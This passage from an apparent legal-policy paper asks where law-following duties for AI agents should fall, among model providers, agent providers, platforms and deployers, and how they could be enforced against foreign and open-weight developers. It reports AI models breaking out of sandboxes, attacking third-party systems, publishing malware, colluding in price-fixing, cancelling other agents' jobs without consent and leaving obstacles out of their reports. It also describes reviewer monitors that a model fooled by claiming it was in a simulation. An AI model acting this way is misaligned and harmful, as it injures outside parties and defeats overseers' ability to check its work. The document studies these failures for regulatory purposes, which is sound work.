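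It is harder to say what counts as reasonable for an AI. Mihailis Diamantis, another participant in the workshop, would treat an AI as unreasonable if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all humans and AI systems engaged in the same type of conduct. Suppose human collectors make three false threats in every 1,000 conversations, and AI agents on average make one. If each group handles half the conversations, the combined rate is two, and an agent with a rate of 1.5 passes. Once agents handle 90 per cent of the conversations, the combined rate falls to 1.2 and the same agent fails. The standard would rise as agents improved and replaced people, without any new legislation.

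A developer can have a better record than others and still have skipped precautions worth taking. If courts used Diamantis's test to decide how much care a developer owes, a provider whose model passed might skip a $5 million fix that would prevent $45 million of harm. A court could avoid this by treating a low rate of violations only as evidence of reasonable care. The victim could still win by showing that the provider knew of a fix that cost much less than the harm it would have prevented.

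## How much of an agent's conduct the model decides, and how much the system around it

The cost comparison used invented figures for how well a fix in the model or a collector's filter would work. A duty is useful only if the company it binds can change what the agent does. Researchers can test this by running several models in the same setting to see the effect of choices that only model providers make, or by running one model in several settings to see the effect of the instructions, permissions and checks that agent providers, platforms and deployers control.

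The experiments in this section measure harm, recklessness or poor coordination, and legality only indirectly. Computer security tests come closest to measuring lawbreaking, because entering another organisation's computers without permission is usually a crime. An agent that doesn't do this may still break consumer law, where illegal conduct can look much more like ordinary business.

### Different models in the same setting

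In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. For the assessment, its researchers built simulations in which a model could finish its task only by breaking a rule. One was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find hidden information on a target computer. The only solution lay outside the systems the model had permission to enter. The researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

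Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. Six other Claude models fell between 21 and 39 per cent. Another simulation used software and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

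The models ranked differently in the two simulations. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. How well a model follows one kind of rule is therefore weak evidence of how well it follows another, which supports reporting law-following results separately for each area of law. The rates are probably too high as estimates of ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. The newest models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

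OpenAI found a similar gap between two of its own models. It gave them difficult or impossible tasks in a test based on the attack on Hugging Face, without the safeguards it uses in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A start-up that licenses Astra does not control the choice of training data or the grading of the model's work during training, which OpenAI says were among the areas it improved for alignment.

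Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 shows how such a choice can go wrong. The company trained one version partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. It trained a second version without those tasks and also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. The company now regards leaving out those tasks as a mistake. In a later experiment, its researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1.

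No customer could have made that decision, and customers' preferences pushed the company toward the wrong choice. A duty on the model provider would have given the company a reason to accept a less convenient product.

Training can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's imitation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38 per cent of runs. Such retraining is a risk with open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them.

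Anthropic gives the example of a business evaluation in which Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing, a crime in the United States, and justified it to itself. The model had previously described the practice as unethical. A provider therefore cannot meet a law-following duty just by showing that its model can recognise misconduct when asked.

Models also differ in how they treat other people's interests when nobody has given them a rule. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave groups of 4 to 16 researchers one agent each and a shared overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents could cancel or shrink each other's jobs, and groups whose agents did so without consent usually scored higher. Claude Opus 5 agents never acted without consent in this way, Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and the GPT and Qwen models between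 3.9 and 7.1 times. A Claude model judged consent, and the study did not check its judgments against human ones, so the exact figures are less reliable than the large difference between models.

### One model in different settings

Anthropic's researchers also replayed moments from the real incidents after changing the text the model received. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. With the text unchanged, the model acted against the company in 69 per cent of replays. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. When a notice on the company's system stated that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23 per cent, and in most of those replays the model only read information. When the operator's instructions prohibited access, the rate fell to zero.

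An agent provider or deployer can easily add such an instruction. The debt collection start-up could tell its agent never to mention arrest. But somebody has to foresee the violation first, and the start-up cannot list every illegal thing the agent might write. For violations that nobody foresaw, the model's training matters more.

Instructions can also lose their effect quickly. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns had followed. Without a reminder it never stopped. If legal instructions lose their effect in the same way, a platform that repeats a rule just before a risky action may get better compliance than a start-up that states it once at the beginning.

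Another change was to give the agent a way to give up. An internal Anthropic research model had kept looking for a target computer after it shut down. The researchers replayed the run with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, and the model used it every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. When they started the replay later, after the model had spent some time reasoning about whether its surroundings were real, it used the command within ten turns in only 40 per cent of replays. A debt-collection agent with a quota might similarly be less likely to invent threats if it could report that a debtor will not pay, though the researchers did not test this.

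OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI says it substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The agent built on the models could therefore partly correct their weakness. But OpenAI makes both the models and Codex, so the people who wrote the instructions could learn about the weakness from colleagues, while a start-up using the same models would depend on what OpenAI published. Also, failing to report an obstacle is not usually illegal, although it could be if the agent were preparing a report that the law requires to be complete.

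Instructions work less well when the agent lacks the information it needs. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, agents for several people assembled a shared food order or travel booking. One person made a specific request, such as to eat early because of a medication schedule. The request was almost always sent to the agent that completed the order, but that agent received it before acting in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Written rules against overriding others and completing the order early helped somewhat.

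The researchers then reran failed cases with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns with the check and 46 per cent without it. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. Letting only one agent place the order made almost no difference.

Instructions worked much better in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. Opus 5 agents often had the facts they needed but booked a later day. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what it heard and book before ending the call, success rose from 71 to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 per cent for Sonnet 5.

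Case B, where the collector's agent writes to a debtor who has asked for no further contact, resembles the case of the unread messages. A rule about stop requests doesn't help if the agent never sees the debtor's letter. Software can help by blocking each message until the agent has checked an up-to-date list of these requests. Nannini and colleagues likewise treat limits on an agent's privileges as a task for software outside the model.

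An agent's conduct also depends on the people it deals with. Anthropic's AI-run vending machine did much better in the company's offices after Anthropic improved the models and added a second agent as chief executive. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*. A test on a start-up's own staff may miss what happens when customers or debtors try to manipulate the agent, so deployers also need to test it on their own users.

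### Comparing the two effects

The table sets the ranges from the security tests side by side.

| What the researchers varied | What they kept the same | Lowest and highest rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Claude models | Capture-the-flag simulation | 12% and 82% |
| Eight Claude models | Sandbox tasks | 0% and 70% |
| Two OpenAI models | OpenAI's test of authorised targets | 0% and 48% |
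| Notices and instructions about permission | Claude Opus 4.7 at one point in a real incident | 0% and 69% |
| Presence and timing of a reminder about scope | Claude Mythos 5 near harmful actions in a real incident | 10% and 100% |

Changing either the model or the setting can reduce frequent misconduct to very little. The table does not show which matters more, because each range's width depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Without Mythos 5, the top row would run only from 12 to 39 per cent. A direct prohibition is a much stronger change than most differences between two companies' products.

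The model may not decide a fixed share of an agent's conduct, because the effect of changing the model can depend on the system around it, and vice versa. In the cost comparison, for example, the collectors' filters prevented much less harm once the provider had fixed the model. Faults can also build up across components. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that a biased search result or a leading prompt can shape an agent's later actions in ways that are hard to trace to any one part.

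### Teams of agents

An agent's conduct depends on whether it works alone or in a team, as well as on its model. Many companies now divide work among several agents, which may all run on the same model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 consulting and software tasks and found that teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethical ones. A start-up therefore has a commercial reason to use teams even if they are less safe.

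*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In its main test, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the software treated nobody without sepsis.

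The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, usually running each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model provider's tests of a single agent nor a start-up's tests of a team on a different task would have predicted these results.

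The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Averaged across models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to four once the researchers controlled statistically for those three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

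Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat did not reliably help either, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable change combined a safety requirements document with one agent who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. It worked nearly as well on the recommender, except with Claude Opus 4.6, where the team remained eight points behind a single agent.

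Only the company that organises the team can appoint such an agent, so these findings support binding agent providers. They also suggest that a start-up should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, because the same team structure did little damage with one model and a great deal with another. The study used only Claude models, and software that misses sepsis cases is dangerous but not necessarily illegal.

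Srinivasan and colleagues' consulting tasks come closer to case C, because some of the ten client briefs asked for help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. Teams of agents using Claude Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. The gaps between teams and single agents were smaller with most of the newer models. Another Claude model scored the proposals against Anthropic's published principles, so the scores measure ethics in general, not how many proposals would have broken the law.

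### The 2026 test incidents

In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained in July that they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope.

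The models' conduct varied. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Opus 4.7 copied and altered a real company's user records. The internal research model entered an unrelated company's system and withdrew when it recognised the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from doing so, and it then entered a third party's machine.

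In July Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew about to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September, after finding that the models had explained away evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from one incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, so the model was able to recognise one. During the incident, it had clearly identified only 1 per cent of the results as such signs.

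The balance of fault differs between incidents. A clear statement of scope would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, since it stopped in replays when instructions prohibited access. Mythos 5 usually continued even when researchers strengthened the evidence that it was on the real internet, and it abandoned its original route only when a message told it so unambiguously. A working way to quit might have been enough for the early version of Opus 4.6.

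| What went wrong | Who controlled it | Duty that would have covered it |
|---|---|---|
| The models dismissed evidence and acted recklessly | Anthropic, which trained them | Model provider's duty to train and test with care |
| The test environment had internet access | Irregular and Anthropic | Agent platform's duty to restrict access |
| The prompts gave false information and named no limits | Anthropic | Agent provider's duty to write adequate instructions |
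| One model could not end its task | Anthropic | Agent provider's duty to let the agent stop |
| Nobody watched the tests closely enough to intervene | Irregular and Anthropic | Deployer's duty to monitor |

Anthropic filled most of the roles itself, so nearly every duty would have fallen on it. In an ordinary supply chain, the duties would fall on different companies. Suppose a bank buys a start-up's agent to test its own defences, and the agent enters another company's computers. The bank should have specified which systems the agent could enter, and the start-up should have made the agent ask. The platform should have blocked access to everything else. The model provider would be responsible if the model ignored signs that it had reached another company's computers.

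Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. This supports placing a duty on platforms, but two other cases show the limits of such a duty. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given it access. In the other case, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was meant to be isolated and then attacked Hugging Face.

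Many real agents need the internet to do their work, so a platform often has to distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. Anthropic checked whether its safeguards could have done this in the three incidents it studied in depth. Its cyberattack filters would have blocked all three, but they also flag so much legitimate security work that the company does not use them in such security tests. A filter from its coding product would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise.

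A third safeguard, in which another Claude model reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the reviewer accepted this. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, the reviewer flagged about half. But in the internal model's case, the reviewer would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written that it had caused harm. A platform that relies on this kind of review would need to run it both with and without the model's explanations, and the results would still depend partly on the model being checked.

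## Whether the duty can be enforced against foreign and open-weight developers

The company that trains an agent's model makes many of the choices that shape the agent's conduct. A duty on the model provider is harder to enforce if that company is in another country or has published the model's weights so that anyone can run a copy. A debt collector that wants an agent for illegal work therefore has good reason to choose an open-weight model from a foreign developer.

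### Two separate problems

A foreign developer with no office, staff or money in a country is hard to punish, because that country's regulator can fine it but may never collect. The regulator has more power when the developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access. A legislature can forbid local businesses to buy that access, and agents that depend on the model would then stop working.

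Published weights make the duty harder to enforce even when the developer is within the regulator's jurisdiction. Mistral AI, a French company, publishes the weights of many of its models. The EU can fine Mistral, but nobody can retrieve the copies already downloaded. If Mistral corrected a model's tendency to invent threats of arrest, the correction would reach only users who chose to install the new version.

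| | Developer keeps the weights | Developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer inside the jurisdiction | The regulator can fine the developer and order a fix that reaches every user | The regulator can fine the developer, but existing copies stay in use |
| Developer outside the jurisdiction | The regulator can threaten the developer's local sales or block its service | The regulator may have no hold over the developer or the copies |

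Open weights also help a company that wants to obey the law. The start-up in the debt collection example could test an open-weight model as much as it liked without asking the developer, and could train it further to refuse illegal orders. It could also keep using the version that passed its tests, whereas a provider that runs its own model can change it at any time. The enforcement problem comes mainly from users who do not want a law-following agent.

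### Chinese models in Western products

A joint report published in November by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the US economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. According to the report, the models are popular because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. It also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

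Any precise market share would be guesswork. Download counts are a poor guide because a single download may serve a million customers or none. A start-up that builds on a Chinese model may not tell its customers, who may then build further products on top of it. A debt collector, for example, may not know which company trained the model that writes its letters. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry about companies unwittingly adopting Chinese AI through open-source software.

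The House report's foreword compares these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small and rural US carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. The comparison is a good argument for acting before a technology becomes hard to remove, but it concerns foreign control and national security. A model is no more likely to threaten debtors because its developer is Chinese. The report also warns that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is more relevant to a law-following duty because, if the finding is right, a start-up's own tests could miss the difference too.

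### The EU's reach over foreign providers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act binds anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. It also binds foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if people use the output in the EU. A debt collector in Texas whose agent writes to debtors in Spain would therefore come under the Act, although few of its rules would apply unless the agent were classed as high-risk.

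Under the EU AI Act, a developer can place a model on the market without selling it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat uploading a model to a public repository for download as placing it on the market, as long as the upload is part of a commercial activity. The company that developed the model is the provider, even though another company runs the repository. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights this way therefore has duties under the Act.

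Providers outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they release a model there. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, the representative checks that the provider has prepared the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it suspects that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office someone in Europe to contact and may give it an early warning. But the representative cannot change the model, and if it resigns over a suspected breach, the Office loses its contact when it needs one.

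EU law usually adds another safeguard for foreign products by giving duties to the importer, and the Act does this for AI systems. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the importer and distributor roles do not apply to general-purpose models. So if a foreign laboratory ignores the Act, a European company does not normally inherit the laboratory's duties just by bringing the model into the EU.

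Older models have extra time. Providers that released a model in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The open-source exemption

The Act does not require foreign developers of free and open-source models to appoint a representative. The European Commission's *Article 53* text also exempts providers of such models from documenting them for regulators and for companies that build on them, but the duties on copyright and training data still apply.

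To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it permits only research or requires very large users to pay. The developer may sell optional support. The licence may also include narrow safety terms that forbid seriously dangerous uses, though a collector that plans to break the law is unlikely to respect them.

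The exemption removes the duty that would help the start-up most. The start-up can test the weights itself, but it cannot tell from them which behaviour the developer rewarded in training or which faults the developer already knows about. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) describes a partial remedy in the Act's rule on written agreements with suppliers of high-risk systems, which exempts open-source parts but not general-purpose models. If its agent were high-risk, the start-up could therefore demand an agreement even from the developer of a free model, though a developer on another continent that earns nothing from the start-up might not reply.

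Meyers and colleagues also note that providers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after release. These providers and the companies that build on their models do not have to tell each other about serious incidents either. If one start-up discovered that a popular free model generated false threats of arrest, the Act would not ensure that the others heard about it.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so much depends on the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training computation is

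C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 20 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 10^24 operations, so the model falls below the threshold and keeps the exemption unless the Commission designates it. It could still write a convincing illegal threat.

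The Act similarly exempts free and open-source AI systems, including agent software, unless they are high-risk or come under its prohibitions or transparency rules. A collector could combine an exempt model with exempt software, leaving mainly its own duties as a deployer.

### Modified models

A company that alters someone else's model can become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the model above, that third would be 2 × 10^24 operations. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

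Even then, the new provider has to document only its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that the guidelines are not binding.

This test spares thousands of businesses that make small, harmless adjustments, but it fits a law-following duty poorly. People who hold a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it with far less than a third of the original computation. They would usually not become the provider by doing so, and the original developer could fairly say that the altered model was no longer its work.

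A legislature could instead base responsibility on how a modified model behaves, so that anyone who supplies one commercially is responsible for it if it fails law-following tests that the original passed. The rule would miss people who alter a model for their own use or give it away anonymously. It would also make honest suppliers repeat tests after small changes, though a short standard test for minor modifications would reduce that burden.

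### Models whose developers exclude the EU

A foreign developer may try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe. Suppose a laboratory supplies a model to the start-up outside the EU, and the start-up then sells its agent in France. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market with the agent, and the laboratory is still the model's provider. But if the laboratory has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, the start-up becomes the provider.

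This rule ensures that someone within the EU's legal reach is responsible, but that party may know very little about the model. The start-up would have to document a training process it never saw and summarise data it never had. It probably could not rely on the open-source exemption either, because a licence that excludes the EU does not let everyone use the model freely. A careful start-up would therefore choose another model.

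The rule is still a useful precedent for a law-following duty. A statute could make the agent provider responsible for testing the model whenever no model provider within the jurisdiction has accepted that duty. The start-up would not need the laboratory's training records, because it can test an open-weight model in simulated conversations with debtors.

### Fines and recalls

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or refusing access for an evaluation. A €15 million fine would take more than a third of a year's turnover from a laboratory with a turnover of €40 million, but a laboratory that earns nothing in Europe and never plans to could ignore the fine.

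Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal stops everyone in the EU from using a model that the provider runs itself. But if the provider has published the weights, it can take down only its own files, and other people can keep running and sharing their copies. Article 93 covers only providers, so the Commission cannot use it to order people who hold copies to delete them.

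A recall would still have some effect. Large companies would probably stop using a model the Commission had declared unsafe, because their lawyers and insurers would object. But a debt collector that deliberately orders illegal threats would keep using it.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The news site Forkast reports that more than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but gives the date as 29 August. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped from tests. Stanciuc reports that the Commission asked whether the agents had attacked any organisations in the EU, but had not opened formal proceedings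 by early December.

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the easier foreign developers to regulate. Both could lose European customers, and both signed the Code of Practice. A laboratory that publishes its weights and sells nothing in Europe would be a better test of whether the duty can be enforced.

Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings under it against X, TikTok and AliExpress, among others, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. TikTok and AliExpress both had Chinese owners, so the Commission is evidently willing to pursue Chinese companies. But both had millions of users in Europe and strong reasons to cooperate.

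Staffing limits how many cases the AI Office can handle. It has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 staff in total, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to a report cited by Christoph.

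A team of that size can question 30 companies, but it could not find and examine every altered copy of every open-weight model. It will depend on others to report problems, and the AI Office has set up separate channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. The start-up could use the last channel to report a model that invents threats.

### Whether US states could collect a penalty

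The frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois define developers by training computation and revenue, so a foreign laboratory can meet the definitions. Because the statutes count affiliates' revenue, a laboratory that belongs to a large technology group would exceed the threshold of $500 million a year. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, earns far more than that. An independent laboratory with revenue of $200 million would be exempt from most of the duties.

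The computing threshold excludes more models. The imaginary model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations used 6 per cent of the 10^26 that the statutes require. Its developer would not count as a frontier developer unless another of its models passed the threshold. A state that wanted to cover ordinary lawbreaking would need a much lower threshold, such as the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses to help identify a general-purpose model.

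If a foreign laboratory met both tests and broke the law, the state's attorney general would first need a court with jurisdiction over it. US law generally requires the laboratory to have directed its business at the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would usually be enough, but publishing weights for anyone to download is a much weaker basis. If the laboratory is in China, the Chinese authorities would then have to deliver the court papers under an international treaty, which can take many months.

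If the state won, it could collect from the laboratory's American bank accounts and subsidiaries, or from customers who owed it money. A Chinese court would be unlikely to help, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines. A laboratory that earned $5 million a year from American customers would probably pay a $1 million penalty to keep them, but one that gave its model away would not have that reason to pay.

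Enforcement may become easier as Chinese companies try to earn more abroad. The House Committee on Homeland Security describes open-weight release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries more dependent, and says the money-making phase has begun. A company with paying customers in the United States has assets that a court can seize. States could also require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, as the EU does, and to post a bond to cover penalties. Only developers that wanted American business would comply, and those that gave their weights away could keep releasing them without complying.

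### Whom China's own rules bind

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, mainly bind companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, including those that give other businesses access to a model. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. The internet regulator can have access to foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

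In the debt collection example, China's measures apply first to whoever provides the service, which could be the start-up or a model provider that sells access. They do not cover a laboratory just because people abroad download its weights, so other governments cannot rely on them to protect their own residents. Even a model trained to follow Chinese law closely might be inaccurate about American debt collection rules or give them little weight.

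### Binding the deployer, the agent provider or the host

When a legislature cannot enforce the duty against a developer, it can still bind the companies that bring the developer's model to local customers. Of these, the deployer is the easiest to find. A debt collector that writes to Americans, for example, must obey the debt collection statute no matter which model it uses or where that model came from.

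This approach doesn't work against deployers that are abroad, such as a gang that poses as a collector, or those with too little money to pay damages. A knowledge standard would also excuse businesses that never asked which model their agent used. Requiring every deployer to record its agent's model would be an inexpensive way to prevent this, as long as suppliers had to provide the information. Testing would cost more, and a small collector could seldom afford it.

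Binding the agent provider avoids most of that cost, because the start-up can test once for all its customers. Start-ups using the same open-weight model would still repeat tests that a cooperative developer could have run once, but they could share the results, and a regulator could publish tests of the most popular free models. The duty would not cover a collector that builds its own agent from free software and a downloaded model, although banks and email services could refuse to deal with that agent.

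Some companies that host open-weight models run them on their own computers and sell access. These hosts can suspend customers and filter illegal output, so they could take on many of the duties of a model provider against which the law can't be enforced. Lawful users would lose some privacy, since the host would have to examine their messages, and they might have fewer models to choose from if hosts dropped those that were expensive to test.

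Other hosts run repositories where people download weights. These hosts can remove a model or attach a warning, but they cannot see what anyone does with a downloaded copy. Meyers and colleagues observe that the AI Act barely addresses hosting platforms, even though they could be pivotal in monitoring risks and sharing information. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host other companies' models, were among the supporters of the project that produced the paper. The Act also leaves in place the EU rules that generally protect hosts from liability for illegal material they do not know about.

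Repositories could have a modest duty to publish law-following test results beside each popular model and pass on reports of serious faults. This would help honest start-ups at little cost to them. It would do almost nothing to stop a collector from finding a model that obeys illegal orders, and the published results might help it choose one.

### Duties on possession

A ban on possessing lawless agents would cover people who run one without a supplier. O'Keefe and colleagues include such a ban in their sample rules and note that the law already regulates possession of some other digital material. They also warn that strict limits on who may possess agents could create new risks if agents become as powerful as they expect.

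Deciding which weights the rule covers would be hard, because an agent's conduct depends on its instructions and tools as well as its model. The same weights could be used in both a law-abiding agent and a lawless one. If the rule covered every model that someone could turn into a lawless agent, it would cover all open-weight models. Hobbyists, researchers who study dangerous behaviour and companies that test their own defences would need exceptions or permits.

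Enforcement would also be intrusive. Weights are files that people can copy, rename and store at home, so the police could find them only by searching private computers. The rule would mostly deter businesses with a licence or reputation to lose, and would miss people willing to hide a file.

A narrower offence could follow the laws in many US states against possessing burglary tools, which require an intent to use them for a crime. It would cover a debt collector that kept an altered model to threaten debtors, but not a researcher with the same file. Prosecutors would have to prove the intent, and they would often have no evidence of it until the collector had sent the threats.

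### Duties on computing providers

Training a large model takes many advanced chips, so governments can also pressure a foreign developer through the companies that supply its computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres outside China had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them.

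Losing that access could slow Chinese developers. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access entirely. The rule does not require models to obey the law, and making a model more law-abiding would not exempt its developer from the rule. A government could change that by making access conditional on law-following tests before release. Laboratories that used Chinese chips could refuse, and the government would have to trust or verify the tests of those that accepted.

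Limits on chips may also have less effect than they seem to, because developers can improve a model without simply using more computing power. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Limits on training also do not affect weights that developers have already published.

Using a model takes far less computation than training it. A common estimate is 2N operations for each token the model processes. Suppose the collector uses the imaginary 50-billion-parameter model to write 20,000 messages a year, and each message involves 3,000 tokens of reading and writing. The total is

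2 × (5 × 10^10) × 3,000 × 20,000 = 6 × 10^18 operations

That is one-millionth of the computation used to train the model. A cloud company could not identify such a customer by how much computing power it bought, and the collector could run the model on a computer in its own office.

To catch the collector, cloud companies would have to identify even small customers and inspect what they ran. Every business that rents a server would lose some privacy and face extra paperwork, and the collector could still avoid the checks by buying its own machine. A duty to identify only the largest customers would burden lawful users much less and could help a government find developers that train powerful models. But it would not cover the collector, so only the laws that bind the collector itself would apply to its 20,000 messages.
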